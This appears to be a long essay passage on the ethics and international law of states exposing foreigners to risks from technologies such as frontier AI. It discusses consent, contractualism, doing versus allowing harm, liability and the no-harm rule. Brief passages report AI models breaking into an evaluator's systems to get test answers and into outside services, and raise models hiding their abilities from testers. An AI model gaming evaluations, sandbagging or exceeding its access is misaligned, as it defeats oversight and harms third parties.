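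A more basic problem is that the sum doesn't show who gets the benefits. The project would pass if it earned its owners $81 trillion and everyone else nothing.

### Consent

Requiring everyone's consent would protect people from such a project, but it would also give each of them a veto, so one resident could keep every car out of a town. Häggström notes that the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson thinks it inappropriate to speak of informed consent when people have no veto, since individuals can't opt out.

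Other philosophers ask what people would agree to if they did not know who they were going to be. John Harsanyi assumed they would have an equal chance of being anyone and would choose whatever was best on average. They would accept the project if it were worth more than $10,000 to the average person, which is the same as the $80 trillion test. John Rawls assumed they would not know the odds and would make the worst position as good as possible. If they applied this rule to single risks, they would probably reject the project, but they might reject driving too. According to the encyclopedia, neither thought experiment helps much with real risks, because facing them is very different from not knowing one's place in society.

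### A fair system of risks

Hansson starts from a right not to be put at risk and asks when other considerations override it. Under Hansson's test, as the encyclopedia describes it, people may expose someone to a risk if doing so is part of a fair system of sharing risks and benefits, and the person exposed gains from that system. Drivers, for example, endanger each other, and each gets the use of the roads in return.

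This test distinguishes driving from the project without relying on a particular probability. The project exposes a Bolivian farmer to a 1 in 1,000 chance of death, and she imposes no comparable risk on its owners. Exposing her to that risk wrongs her unless she gets something in return that is worth more to her than avoiding it.

The test works better if it also considers whether modern technology as a whole would benefit her just as much without the owners' project. Otherwise, the owners could defend the project as one part of a system that benefits her, and almost any single danger could be justified in the same way.

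It is also unclear how to apply the test to the hidden gene. The project might be a good bargain for everyone as far as anyone can tell, but it could never be to the advantage of the 8 million carriers.

### Contractualism before and after the outcome

Contractualists disagree about whether people who bear such risks have a special complaint. According to T. M. Scanlon, an act is permissible only if it follows from a principle that nobody can reasonably reject. To apply this test, contractualists usually compare the strongest individual complaint on each side instead of adding complaints together. In Scanlon's example, a worker in a television transmitter room is getting painful electric shocks, and saving him would interrupt a World Cup match for millions of viewers. The viewers' combined annoyance does not justify leaving him there.

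Suppose the only alternative to the project would cause one man to lose his leg. Ex ante contractualists, such as Johann Frick, judge each person's complaint by that person's prospects before the outcome is known. Each of the 8 billion people can complain of a 1 in 1,000 chance of death, which most people would probably prefer to losing a leg for certain. Taken strictly, the view therefore permits the project in order to save the man's leg, even though 8 million people may die.

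Steuwer, who defends a version of this view, thinks complaints can be added together if they are strong enough to be relevant to the opposing complaint. He could therefore reject the project only if a 1 in 1,000 chance of death is close enough in seriousness to a lost leg.

Ex post contractualists consider the people who will in fact die. In the first three versions someone is practically certain to die, and that person's complaint outweighs the leg. But in shared fate even the worst-off person has only a 1 in 1,000 chance of dying. Steuwer uses a case like this to show that ex post contractualists must either permit the gamble, even though it has as many expected deaths as the lottery, or add up the 8 billion small complaints. If they add them up, they must explain why the football fans' complaints do not add up too.

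On Steuwer's own view, the hidden gene case differs from the lottery. Before the project starts, each carrier is certain to die if it goes ahead, so she has a full complaint even though nobody can name her. Frick thinks it matters whether anyone can identify the victims, but Steuwer replies that an act must be justifiable to each person, whether or not anyone can find her. In the lottery, by contrast, nobody is certain to die until the draw. This distinction is clear, but it is hard to believe that it could make 8 million deaths permissible.

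In *Ex Ante and Ex Post Contractualism*, Suikkanen proposes counting both the harms people suffer and the risks they have to live with. The lottery's victims would then have a complaint about their deaths, and everyone else would have one about the risk.

In *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions*, Endörfer argues that ex ante contractualism cannot explain why the victims of useful but risky practices should receive compensation. Compensation often makes such practices easier to accept. It could help bereaved families after the lottery, but after a shared-fate disaster there would be nobody to pay or receive it. *Risk Impositions, Genuine Losses, and Reparability as a Moral Constraint* proposes that people may not impose a risk of harm that nobody could realistically repair. This rule handles shared-fate cases well, but its defenders still have to explain why people may drive,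 since nobody can repair a road death either.

### When nobody knows the probability

The discussion so far has assumed that everyone knows the chance of death is 1 in 1,000, but in real decisions such probabilities are seldom known. Hansson (2004) writes in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk* that people who treat probabilities as known usually do so to simplify the problem.

Not knowing the probability doesn't make a project safer. If the evidence makes a risk of zero and a risk of 1 in 500 equally likely, a developer should expect as many deaths as if it knew the risk was 1 in 1,000. The developer may have a further reason to wait, because research could show which figure is right.

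In "Imposing Risks", Thomson imagined turning on her stove and accidentally causing her neighbour's death. She thought it was permissible to turn on the stove, but that she ought not to have caused the death. Oberdiek judges risks by the evidence instead of by how things turn out. According to a review in Jotwell, he thinks people must take reasonable care to investigate before they act, within the limits of what they can find out. On this view, an unforeseeable fault in the stove could excuse Thomson, but a developer that never checked for faults would not have that excuse.

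Before testing the first atomic bomb in 1945, the physicists who built it studied whether the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. They concluded that this was very unlikely, but wrote in their report that further work was "highly desirable". The fact that the atmosphere did not ignite does not show that the test was permissible, just as a bridge that had an even chance of collapsing was not safe to use merely because it held.

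### AI as an imposed risk

Häggström applies these ideas to companies that release frontier AI. He compares them with a taxi driver who offers to jump an opening drawbridge, which would save five minutes at a 1 percent risk of killing everyone in the car. Writing just before OpenAI released GPT-5, he pointed to three differences that he thought made the company's position worse than the driver's:

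- Nobody had a reliable estimate of the probability of catastrophe.
- Far more was at stake.
- The driver asked his passengers, while OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had asked few or none of the 8 billion people concerned.

The second difference is less clearly on Häggström's side, since the benefits of AI could also be much greater than five minutes saved.

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson suggested the term "Faust parameter" for the largest chance of human extinction a person would accept from AI development, and put his own at 2 percent. That means 160 million expected deaths, twenty times as many as in the 1 in 1,000 project. Aaronson argued that humanity faces other dangers anyway and that AI might save it from them. If AI reduced those dangers by more than 2 percentage points, everyone's prospects would improve. But Aaronson could be wrong about how much AI would reduce them,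 and his willingness to accept the risk does not entitle him to impose it on others.

Häggström warns against applying such a figure to each new model. If each release carried a 2 percent risk, humanity would have slightly less than an even chance of surviving 35 of them. He puts the present danger well above 10 percent and thinks developers should have to show that the danger is small before they release a model. He doubts that their current tests can show this, because testers cannot try every situation and a capable model might hide its abilities.

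*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 272 experts about 24 kinds of risk. They gave each kind more than a 5 percent chance of a catastrophic outcome, even if companies and governments took cost-effective precautions. These figures can't be compared directly with a 1 in 1,000 chance of death for each person, because a catastrophe need not kill everyone. A 5 percent chance of a disaster that killed a million people at random would give each person about a 1 in 160,000 chance of death.

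As *AI survival stories, types of risk, and the precautionary principle* (2025) explains, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne start from the assumption that powerful AI will destroy humanity and ask what might save it. On this approach, a developer who claims a risk of only 1 in 1,000 has to explain why survival is so likely. Getting the risk that low would take ten independent safeguards if each had an even chance of failing. But according to the encyclopedia, safeguards are seldom independent. For example, three safety valves in one factory can all fail in the same fire.

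Even a reliable estimate of the risk would not settle what developers may do. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) says that defining acceptable risk from frontier AI in a way meaningfully tied to harm is an unsolved problem.

### Foreigners without a vote

Everyone in the 1 in 1,000 project faces the same danger, but foreigners usually have no say in the laws that govern it. Haines argues that this makes the risk harder to justify to them. He thinks people can be presumed to consent to the risks of a society that regulates dangers, compensates victims and represents everyone affected. A driver who obeys fair pollution laws need not ask each of her compatriots for permission, but she can't presume that foreigners consent, because they don't share a society of this kind with her.

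Haines directs this argument against Michael Blake, who holds that people owe each other more when they share a state. Haines thinks that where risk is concerned, people may owe more to those outside their state.

The argument is convincing for ordinary pollution, but a vote does much less to justify a 1 in 1,000 chance of death. A citizen who voted against the project and lost has not consented to that risk. Citizens can therefore still complain about the danger, and foreigners can also complain that they had no vote. This additional complaint is a reason for a state to give foreigners some say before it endangers them, but it does not make a foreigner's death worse than a citizen's, so it is no reason to set w above 1.

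Haines says that people who endanger foreigners must stop, build shared institutions with them, or let them immigrate. Immigration could help Bangladeshis whose land is flooding, but it would not make anyone safer from a global hazard. A Bolivian who moved to the source state might eventually gain a vote on the project, but her chance of dying would still be 1 in 1,000.

Institutions shared between countries would answer the complaint better than a national election could. Häggström wants AI companies to obtain democratic consent through elections in which well-informed voters treat the danger as the central issue. But an election held only in the United States would represent about 4 percent of the people at risk.

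## Whether permitting private developers counts as imposing their risk

Even if exposing foreigners to a serious risk of death wrongs them, a government can reply that it isn't the one exposing them. In the regulator example, private companies develop the technology and the government only declines to require safeguards. If the government is therefore a bystander, it has at most a duty to aid the foreigners, which many statists consider fairly weak. But if permitting the companies to proceed counts as endangering people, the duty not to harm applies, and nearly all statists accept that duty.

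### Doing, allowing and enabling

Philosophers often discuss this problem using the example of a cart on a hill. If John pushes the cart and it rolls into Tom, John does harm. If the cart is already rolling and John could stop it with a rock but doesn't, he only allows harm. The hard case is when a rock already lies in the cart's path and John removes it.

Barry and Øverland, in *Are trade subsidies and tariffs killing the global poor?*, put the hard case in a third category, enabling harm. They ask whether the agent contributed to the injury by doing something, rather than by not doing something, and whether an unbroken causal process runs from what he did to the injury. Someone who does harm meets both conditions, and someone who allows it meets neither. When John removes the rock, he meets only the first, because nothing he sets in motion reaches Tom.

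Ordinary people seem to recognise the third category, though not very consistently. In *Doing, Allowing, and Enabling Harm*, Barry, Lindauer and Øverland gave each of 240 Americans one version of such a case. When John did not know that Tom was there, 63 percent called removing the rock "enabling". When he knew and could easily have left the rock alone, only 37 percent did, just one more person than chose "doing harm". But more than half also chose "enabling" when John pushed the cart without knowing about Tom, although pushing it is supposed to be a clear case of doing harm. In another experiment, on who owes compensation, people treated enabling more like doing harm if the agent was culpable and more like allowing it if he was innocent.

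Other philosophers keep only two categories, doing and allowing harm, and sort the hard cases between them. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, Philippa Foot treated enabling as a kind of allowing. Jeff McMahan thinks someone who withdraws a barrier to harm merely allows the harm if he provided the barrier himself and it either needs his continued effort or hasn't yet started to work. Otherwise he does harm. On his view, a man who phones his accountant to cancel a payment that would have saved a poor village lets the villagers die. But if a firefighter has set up a net under someone falling from a burning building, an enemy who pulls the net away kills the person falling.

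### The case that the state only allows the risk

The company trains the model, decides how carefully to test it and releases it. Its decision-makers are adults who could choose otherwise, and the government has not told them to endanger anyone. Foot thought it mattered greatly whether we start the sequence of events that kills people or allow it to continue. Here the company starts the sequence and the government allows it to continue, as John does when he fails to put a rock in front of the cart.

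Sunstein and Vermeule (2005), in *Is Capital Punishment Morally Required?*, deny that a government can be a bystander in this way. They were writing about the death penalty and assumed, from disputed studies, that each execution prevents about eighteen murders. But their argument about omissions is more general:

1. A government decides what people may and may not do, so it always has some policy towards private conduct.
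2. Leaving an activity unregulated is one of these policies, and it gives some people legal rights at the expense of others.
3. A government that leaves a dangerous activity unregulated has therefore acted.

Suppose a homeowner sues a factory for polluting the air and loses. Sunstein and Vermeule say that the court has taken a side by giving the factory a right to pollute. An AI developer also depends on rights that the law gives it. Contract law requires its chip suppliers to deliver, property law keeps intruders out of its data centres, and liability law determines who bears the loss if a model hurts someone.

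### Replies to both sides

In *Deontology, Political Morality, and the State*, Lee accepts that governments cannot avoid acting but thinks Sunstein and Vermeule have attacked the distinction between action and inaction, which differs from the relevant one between doing and allowing harm. The man who phones his accountant acts, yet he only allows the villagers to die. An actor who fails to turn up spoils the play through inaction. So a decision not to regulate can be an act and still only allow harm.

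Lee also thinks Sunstein and Vermeule's argument leads to implausible conclusions. Congress repealed the national speed limits in 1995, and one study attributed 12,545 road deaths over the next ten years to the repeal. Their argument seems to imply that the federal government killed those people. It would be more natural to say that bad drivers killed many of them and that Congress made a choice it should have to answer for.

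Foreigners might not benefit if the distinction between permitting and causing deaths disappeared. *Killing in Good Conscience* objects that Sunstein and Vermeule's reasoning would justify other state injustices besides executions. If permitting a death is no different from causing one, a government may cause some deaths whenever this prevents a larger number. It could run a lethal project itself, over foreigners' objections, if it expected the project to save more people than it killed. The duty not to harm would then require governments only to keep the total number of deaths low.

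A better reply to the claim that the state is a bystander is that the state stops other people from helping, which a bystander doesn't do. If Bolivians tried to disable a dangerous laboratory in the source state, that state's police would arrest them, and its army would resist a Bolivian raid. The state is like a man who fails to rescue a drowning child and also keeps everyone else away from the pond. On Barry and Øverland's definitions, this is enabling, because the state acts to block people who would otherwise prevent the harm.

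The state can answer that it protects every building in its territory, not just laboratories, and that Bolivians too would be in more danger if countries raided each other's laboratories. That may well justify stopping Bolivians from raiding its laboratories. But if a state forbids everyone else to deal with a danger, it takes on some responsibility for dealing with that danger itself.

A government's reasons for not regulating may also matter. Warren Quinn imagined a passenger who could stop a train before it runs over someone tied to the track, but lets it continue because he wants to reach his destination. Quinn thought that this passenger kills the person, because he is using the train's motion for his own purpose. If he failed to stop the train for an unrelated reason, and would not have minded someone else stopping it, he would only let the person die. A government that refuses to regulate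 its developers because it wants them to beat a rival country resembles the passenger who wants to reach his destination. The comparison is imperfect because a company, unlike a train, makes its own decisions.

### From silence to direct development

States can do much more than fail to regulate. Their involvement, from weakest to strongest, can take these forms:

1. **Silence:** the state has no specific rules for the activity.
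2. **Licence:** it reviews the activity and approves it.
3. **Limited liability:** it restricts how much victims can recover, or from whom.
4. **Blocking stricter local rules:** it stops its own provinces or cities from requiring more.
5. **Subsidy:** it helps to pay for the developer's electricity or computing.
6. **Procurement:** it buys what the developer makes.
7. **Direct development:** it builds the technology itself, as the American government built the first atomic bomb.

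The United States has said little at the first two steps but has done a good deal at the later ones. The June 2026 order on testing before release did not require licences. But a December 2025 order directed the Justice Department to form a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. Another, in July 2025, sped up permits for large data centres and called for financial support, which could include loans, grants and tax incentives. The Defense Department awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each in 2025. That November, the president directed the Energy Department to build a platform for training scientific models on federal data, which is direct development, though not of a general-purpose frontier model.

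China comes closer to licensing. Under rules in force since August 2023, a company must pass a security assessment and register its algorithm before it offers the public a generative AI service that could sway public opinion. The rules cover services for people in mainland China and exempt models that a company develops without offering them to the public, or offers only abroad, so they do little to protect foreigners. China also subsidises its developers. Several cities give them vouchers towards the cost of computing, and in January 2025 state-backed investors set up an AI fund of about 60 billion yuan.

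The British government chose a milder combination. In January 2025 it adopted a plan that promised data centre developers special zones with quicker planning decisions and better access to power, and researchers twenty times as much public computing capacity by 2030. Its AI Security Institute tests advanced models but has no power to forbid their release. According to Porcaro's *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way* (2026), the institute reported in July 2026 that a model had tried to find the answers to a test by breaking into the institute's own systems. Because the government runs such tests, it could hardly claim later that it was unaware of the danger.

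These steps measure how involved a state is in an activity, not how dangerous the activity is. A state that licenses developers and inspects them strictly is more involved than one that has no rules for them, but it probably keeps foreigners safer. A theory that holds states responsible only from the second step upwards would therefore give them a reason not to regulate.

### Where each theory draws the line

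Philosophers did not design their tests for governments and AI companies, but applying them gives very different answers:

| Theory | The state first shares in imposing the risk at | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Sunstein and Vermeule | Silence | Leaving an activity unregulated is a policy |
| Barry and Øverland | Licence, as an enabler | The state lifts a barrier |
| McMahan | Blocking local rules | The state removes protection that someone else provided |
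| Foot | Subsidy | The state helps to keep the dangerous activity going |
| Hanser and Rickless | Direct development | Enabling without malice is no worse than allowing |

Barry and Øverland would count a state as an enabler even at the first step if it keeps others from intervening. On McMahan's test, the US federal government merely allows the resulting harm if it repeals its own safety law, because it provided that law and had to keep enforcing it. If it blocks California's law, it does harm, because it removes a barrier that someone else provided. But McMahan accepts that several agents can act as a team, and a Bolivian might reasonably regard the federal government and California as parts of the same state.

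Woollard (2019), in *Barry and Øverland on doing, allowing, and enabling harm*, argues that whether removing a barrier does harm or merely allows it depends on who has a claim to the barrier. Suppose a parked car is shielding Victor from a rolling boulder, and Bob drives it away. Bob does harm to Victor if the car is Victor's, but merely allows harm if it is Bob's. Californians have a claim to the protection of California's law, but Bolivians probably don't, so blocking the law might do harm to Californians while only allowing harm to Bolivians. It would be much worse for the source state to pressure Bolivia into repealing one of its own laws, because that would be like taking Victor's car.

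Foot's line is hard to place because, as Woollard has argued, her account doesn't explain how sustaining a harmful sequence differs from removing an obstacle to it. Subsidies are still harder to excuse than most of the earlier steps. Barry (2019), in *Harm, responsibility, and enforceability*, says that a country selling arms to a dictator who terrorises his people contributes to the harm by enabling it, and that knowingly supplying the means is an especially bad way to do so. A government that pays for computing because it wants more capable models also knows that it is helping to produce them, although electricity is not a weapon and most of what a data centre does is harmless.

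A government might say that private investors would have paid for the computing anyway. Barry answers such excuses by arguing that if ten people push a boulder onto someone when five would have been enough, all ten contribute to his death.

Even so, enabling harm seems easier to justify than doing it. Barry and Øverland imagine a subsidy that would prevent all 10,000 deaths from poverty in one poor country but cause 1,000 more in another. They think the subsidy may be permissible, whereas killing 1,000 people to save 10,000 would not be. Similarly, a government could more easily justify subsidising a risky technology that was likely to cure diseases than building the technology itself. Most government support for AI developers is enabling in this sense, so governments owe foreigners more than a bystander would, but perhaps less than if they had built the models themselves.

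### Strict liability for frontier developers

The third step is limited liability, through which governments decide how much of the risk victims bear. Company law normally protects shareholders from losing more than they invested, and some industries have also had a special cap on liability, as American nuclear operators did under the Price-Anderson Act. How much risk victims bear depends just as much on the rule for when a developer must pay at all.

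The usual rule in the United States is negligence, under which a developer pays for harm it causes only if it failed to take reasonable care. Under strict liability, it pays however careful it was. Courts apply strict liability to a few unusually dangerous activities, such as blasting with dynamite, because these activities carry a serious risk even when everyone is careful.

Porcaro wants to add advanced AI to this list. He points to an incident in which OpenAI tested a model with few safeguards and it broke into at least four outside services. One was the AI company Hugging Face, and OpenAI took nearly a week to realise that its own model was responsible. The stolen data were fairly harmless, mostly answers to a test of hacking skill. Porcaro argues that strict liability would spare juries from deciding what reasonable care means in a fast-changing field, and would stop companies from passing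 their costs on to the public. The Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on the dangers of AI, made a narrower proposal the same month. *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (Tsalidis 2026) would apply strict liability to developers of the most powerful systems if those systems cause a catastrophe.

Courts might not accept this argument. Porcaro concedes that they have traditionally reserved the category for activities that threaten injury or property damage, not stolen data. In *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024) add that courts are reluctant to add activities to the category and seldom hold manufacturers strictly liable for a dangerous object once they have sold it. Legislatures could change both rules.

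A more serious problem is that a company can't pay more than it has. Suppose a company worth $1 trillion is developing the technology in the regulator example. A catastrophe would kill a million people, and at $10 million each the damages would total $10 trillion. The company could lose only $1 trillion, so cutting the risk by one percentage point would save it at most $10 billion in expected damages. It would have no financial reason to spend $20 billion on the safeguards, even though they are worth $100 billion if everyone's life counts equally.

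Strict liability therefore suits break-ins and local accidents better than the catastrophes for which Tsalidis proposes it, unless developers must also carry very large insurance. Van der Merwe and his co-authors conclude that liability should supplement safety regulation and cannot replace it. They also note that victims scattered across many jurisdictions find it harder to sue. This particularly affects foreigners, who would have to sue in the developer's country or persuade its courts to enforce a judgment from their own.

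### If the state only allows the risk

Even if all these arguments fail and a state that permits its developers merely allows them to endanger people, the state may still owe foreigners more than ordinary aid, because it alone has authority over those developers.

Lee argues that the difference between doing and allowing harm matters less when the agent has a duty to protect the victim. If Sophie could free her own five children from a deadly prison camp only by shooting a murderer, her duty to protect them might outweigh her duty not to kill him. This argument applies to citizens, whom the state has promised to protect, but it doesn't obviously apply to foreigners. A duty to control dangerous people, however, depends on the agent's relation to the person causing the danger, so it can be owed to anyone that person threatens.

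A mother whose young son is firing an air rifle into the street has to take the rifle away, even at some trouble to herself, and she owes this to passing tourists as much as to her neighbours. A stranger who sees the boy might only have to shout a warning. But part of the mother's duty comes from her son being too young to be responsible for himself, which isn't true of the people who run AI companies.

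Suppose a landlord learns that a tenant is storing explosives that could destroy the house next door. He did not put them there, but he can end the lease and the neighbours can't. He also takes rent from the tenant, as a state takes taxes from its companies. Saying that the neighbours are not his tenants would be a poor excuse for doing nothing. He could fairly say that they can call the police, in which case his duty may amount to little more than making the call himself. Foreigners have no police force to call when a state lets its companies endanger them.

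The closest comparison is with the police. A city's police need not patrol the next town, but if they know that a gang in their own city is preparing to attack it, they must try to stop the gang. They can't prevent every crime, so their duty is to do what they reasonably can, which resembles the legal standard of due diligence. If they fail, they haven't murdered anyone, but they are more to blame than a distant police force that did nothing.

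Suppose these police stop gangs that attack locals but ignore gangs that attack people from the next town. Sunstein and Vermeule observe that if a state failed to punish the murderers of one racial group, there would be little difference between failing to prevent those murders and authorising them. The same is true of these police, because the gangs would soon learn whom they could safely attack. A government that requires safeguards only against dangers to its own citizens similarly comes close to authorising developers to endanger foreigners.

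In all three cases the duty is stricter than an ordinary duty to aid, but none shows that breaking it is as bad as doing the harm oneself. The legal scholar Carol Steiker, whom Lee discusses, makes this point about a mother who fails to protect her child from being murdered by her boyfriend. The mother is guilty of first-degree murder only if she wanted the child to die. She is guilty of a lesser homicide if she knew of the danger and ignored it, and of a still lesser one if she didn't know but should have.

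A duty to control also changes who can complain about the cost of safeguards. When a government gives aid, it spends money that its citizens were entitled to keep. But if the companies would wrong foreigners by exposing them to this risk, the companies were never entitled to the $20 billion they would save by doing so. A government that makes them pay for safeguards is therefore not asking them to be generous, just as the mother is not asking for generosity when she takes away the rifle.

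## What international law requires of the state where the hazard arises

International law requires a state to take reasonable care that activities in its territory do not cause significant harm in other countries. Lawyers call this the no-harm rule. It covers what private companies do as well as what the state does itself.

### From a smelter to the climate

In the 1920s and 1930s, sulphur dioxide from a privately owned smelter at Trail, in British Columbia, drifted across the border and damaged farms in Washington State. In 1941 an arbitration tribunal decided that a state may not conduct or permit activities in its territory that injure another country by fumes, at least when the damage is serious and the evidence is clear. The word "permit" mattered because the Canadian government did not run the smelter.

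The International Court of Justice's *Obligations of States in respect of Climate Change* (2025) traces the rule from this award through several later cases. In 1946, two British warships struck mines in Albanian waters. The Court, the United Nations' highest, never established who had laid the mines, but in 1949 it held Albania responsible because Albania must have known about them and had warned nobody. In 1996 it added that states must respect the environment of areas that no state controls.

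The International Law Commission, a group of legal experts elected by the UN General Assembly, turned the rule into detailed instructions in its *Draft articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities, with commentaries* (2001). The articles apply to lawful activities that create a risk of significant harm abroad, including a low probability of disastrous harm. The technology in the regulator example, with its 2 percent chance of killing 950,000 foreigners, would easily qualify.

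The General Assembly only "took note" of the articles (Pemmaraju 2023, *Articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities*), and states have not turned them into a treaty. They therefore matter mainly where they describe customary law, the practices that states generally follow because they believe the law requires them to.

The International Court of Justice's 2025 climate opinion confirmed that the core of the rule is customary law. The court held unanimously that states must take care to prevent significant harm to the climate, even though every country's emissions contribute to that harm and none cause it alone. It rejected some governments' argument that the rule covers only direct damage by one country to another.

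The rule is hard to apply to AI because the climate opinion is about harm to the environment, and an AI catastrophe could kill a million people without causing any. A lawyer would therefore have to rely on the broader principle from the Albanian case, that a state may not knowingly let others use its territory to violate other states' rights.

The International Law Commission's articles cover harm to people only if it results from an activity's "physical consequences". In a 2001 draft of its commentary, the Commission explained that a stockpile of weapons creates a physical risk because it might explode by accident, but that the possibility of someone deciding to use the weapons in a war does not count. An AI system that escaped its operators' control and shut down a foreign power grid might resemble the accidental explosion, but a terrorist's use of a model to design a virus looks more like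 the deliberate use of weapons in a war. A state could therefore argue that the articles do not cover some of the dangers that governments fear most.

### The state's own failure to regulate

A private company's acts are not normally acts of the state. If a Norwegian factory poisons a Swedish river, the poisoning is not legally Norway's act, but Norway has a duty to regulate the factory and commits a wrong if it neglects that duty. The International Court of Justice applies the same reasoning to greenhouse gases. A government that fails to limit companies' emissions is responsible for that failure, even if the emissions themselves are not attributed to it.

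The law can hold a state responsible without settling whether permitting a danger is morally the same as imposing it. In 1986, a fire at a warehouse near Basel owned by the chemical company Sandoz sent pesticides into the Rhine. The Swiss government had not started the fire, but it accepted responsibility for regulating the industry inadequately, according to the International Law Commission.

A state can't excuse itself by pointing out that its laws are weak. During the American Civil War, a private British shipyard built the *Alabama* for the Confederacy, which used it to attack Union merchant ships. Britain, which was neutral, argued that it owed the United States only the care that governments "ordinarily employ in their domestic concerns". The arbitrators objected that a neutral state must also amend its laws if they are too weak for it to meet its obligations. By the same reasoning,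 the American government could not answer a complaint about its AI developers by saying that Congress had never given anyone the power to stop them.

A state's support for a hazardous activity can also count against it. The Court said that licensing fossil fuel exploration and subsidising fossil fuels may form part of a breach. A government that paid for its developers' computing while ignoring the danger would presumably be in a worse legal position than one that only ignored the danger.

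According to the Court, a state can be responsible for breaching its duty even if no damage occurs, though damage matters for compensation. The law here is close to the moral view that exposing someone to a grave risk without their consent wrongs them even if no harm results.

### What due diligence demands

The duty is one of due diligence, so a state has to do what it reasonably can to prevent harm but does not have to succeed. The Commission's articles say what this involves. A source state should:

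1. **Assess the risk.** It must look for dangerous activities in its territory and have someone work out what harm they could do abroad.
2. **Require authorisation.** Nobody may begin such an activity, or change it in a major way, without the government's permission. Existing activities need permission too, and the government must be ready to withdraw it.
3. **Notify other states.** It must send those at risk its assessment and the technical information behind it, then wait up to six months for their replies before deciding.
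4. **Consult them.** It must negotiate in good faith about precautions. If it gave no notice and another state has good grounds for concern, it may have to suspend the activity for a reasonable time while they talk.
5. **Keep watching.** It must monitor the activity and share what it learns for as long as the danger lasts. It should also inform the public at risk, including people abroad, and find out what they think.

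Neither of the two main source states of frontier AI meets all these requirements, since American testing before release is voluntary and China's security assessments exclude models offered only abroad. Full compliance would also be slow, because a source state would have to notify nearly 200 governments of a hazard that threatens everyone and perhaps wait six months before each major change.

The articles make a large exception for information that is vital to a state's national security or would reveal industrial secrets. The state may withhold this information but must still disclose as much as it can, such as the general kind of harm to expect. Frontier AI involves both kinds of secret, so other governments might learn little more than that a danger exists.

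A state must take more care when the possible harm is greater. The International Law Commission expects "a much higher standard of care" for activities that could cause rare but grave disasters. It also expects more from rich countries with capable administrations, which is relevant to the United States and China. The International Court of Justice agrees on both points and describes the standard for climate change as "stringent".

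That word may not carry over to AI, because the Court was relying on science it considered beyond dispute, and experts still disagree widely about how likely an AI catastrophe is. But the Court also requires states to seek out evidence, and says that a state fails in its duty by disregarding "plausible indications of potential risks". Governments that have sponsored expert reports on losing control of AI, or seen models misbehave in government tests, would struggle to deny that they had such indications.

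### Human rights across borders

The no-harm rule protects states. If Norway's negligence kills Bolivians, Bolivia may complain, but the victims' families have no claim under the rule. Human rights law does give individuals claims, but a state generally owes duties under that law only to people within its jurisdiction, and courts disagree about who those people are.

The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a UN treaty that protects the right to life, is worded to protect people within a state's territory and subject to its jurisdiction. The International Court of Justice has long held that it can also bind a state acting abroad, for example in territory it occupies. That interpretation does not clearly cover a Bolivian killed by a hazard from a laboratory on another continent. In the climate opinion, the Court declined to say when a state exercises jurisdiction outside its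 territory, because the answer depends on each treaty.

The Inter-American Court of Human Rights took a broad view of jurisdiction in a 2017 advisory opinion that Colombia had requested. It said that if an activity in one country causes a violation of the rights of people in another, those people are within the jurisdiction of the state where the activity takes place, because that state controls the activity and is therefore in a position to prevent the harm. The state does not need to control the other country's territory or the people harmed.

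In *Duarte Agostinho and Others v. Portugal and 32 Others*, decided in April 2024, six young people from Portugal complained to the European Court of Human Rights that the emissions of 33 countries, including their own, endangered them. The Court accepted that governments ultimately control the emissions from their territories and that these emissions affect people elsewhere. It still held that the applicants were within the jurisdiction of Portugal alone, because it feared that a broader view of jurisdiction would extend states' duties to people almost anywhere in the world. The Court also dismissed the complaint against Portugal, because the applicants had not first gone to the Portuguese courts.

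On the same day, the European Court ruled that Switzerland had violated the European Convention on Human Rights by doing too little to protect its residents from climate change. Under the Convention, Switzerland's emissions policy can therefore violate the rights of a woman in Basel but not those of a woman in Lisbon, even if the emissions harm both equally. The protection depends on residence rather than citizenship, so a Portuguese woman who moved to Basel would gain it.

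The Inter-American test makes more sense for a hazard that only the source state can control. The European Court's concern about endless claims is also less persuasive for frontier AI than for climate change, because a few companies in a few countries build the most capable systems. But an AI catastrophe could have victims in every country, so the European Court might well rule the same way.

For now, the disagreement has little practical effect on the main source states. The United States has never ratified the American Convention on Human Rights, and neither regional court can hear a case against it or against China. The UN committee that monitors the Covenant said in 2018 that states must control companies whose activities have a direct and reasonably foreseeable impact on the right to life of people abroad, but its comments are not binding. The United States denies that the Covenant applies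 outside its territory, and China has signed the Covenant but not ratified it.

### Precaution and the right to life

Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, argue that states already have a legal duty to regulate AI because it might cause human extinction. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. The precautionary principle says that where there is a threat of serious or irreversible damage, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures.
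2. This is a general principle of international law, and it now extends beyond the environment to public health and dangerous technologies.
3. Many experts think AI might cause human extinction, which would be irreversible, so their disagreement about the probability does not excuse inaction.
4. The right to life requires states to protect people from threats to their lives, including uncertain ones.
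5. States must therefore regulate AI to reduce the risk of extinction.

The best analogy comes from the climate negotiations of the early 1990s. Scientists were less sure then than they are now that people were warming the planet, but small island states refused to wait for conclusive evidence. Vanuatu's ambassador said, "The proof, we fear, will kill us."

Step 2 is open to dispute. As Druzin and colleagues acknowledge in their notes, a World Trade Organization panel reported in 2006 that no international court had authoritatively recognised precaution as a principle of general or customary law. The legal scholar Arie Trouwborst has argued that, in general international law, precaution applies only to the environment. The climate opinion did not settle the matter, saying only that precaution, "where applicable", guides states in working out what due diligence requires.

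The argument may not need step 2, however. If due diligence already includes precaution, a state that ignores credible evidence of a lethal danger breaches the no-harm rule even if precaution is not a separate principle. That would not settle whether the rule covers the particular ways AI might kill people.

The word "cost-effective" in step 1 is a bigger problem, because whether a measure is worth its cost depends on whose lives count. In the regulator example, the safeguards cost $20 billion, and their benefits are worth $5 billion if w is 0 but $100 billion if w is 1. A government that ignored foreigners could therefore say that it accepted the precautionary principle but had found no cost-effective measure to take.

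Jurisdiction is a problem for step 4, because a European judge would probably say that the source state owes no such duty to people abroad. But human extinction would kill the state's own residents too, so its duty to protect them would require some regulation even if it owed foreigners nothing. That regulation would also benefit foreigners. This argument is weaker for a disaster with mostly foreign victims, and the duty might require only the precautions that were reasonable for the residents' sake.

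### Courts and compensation

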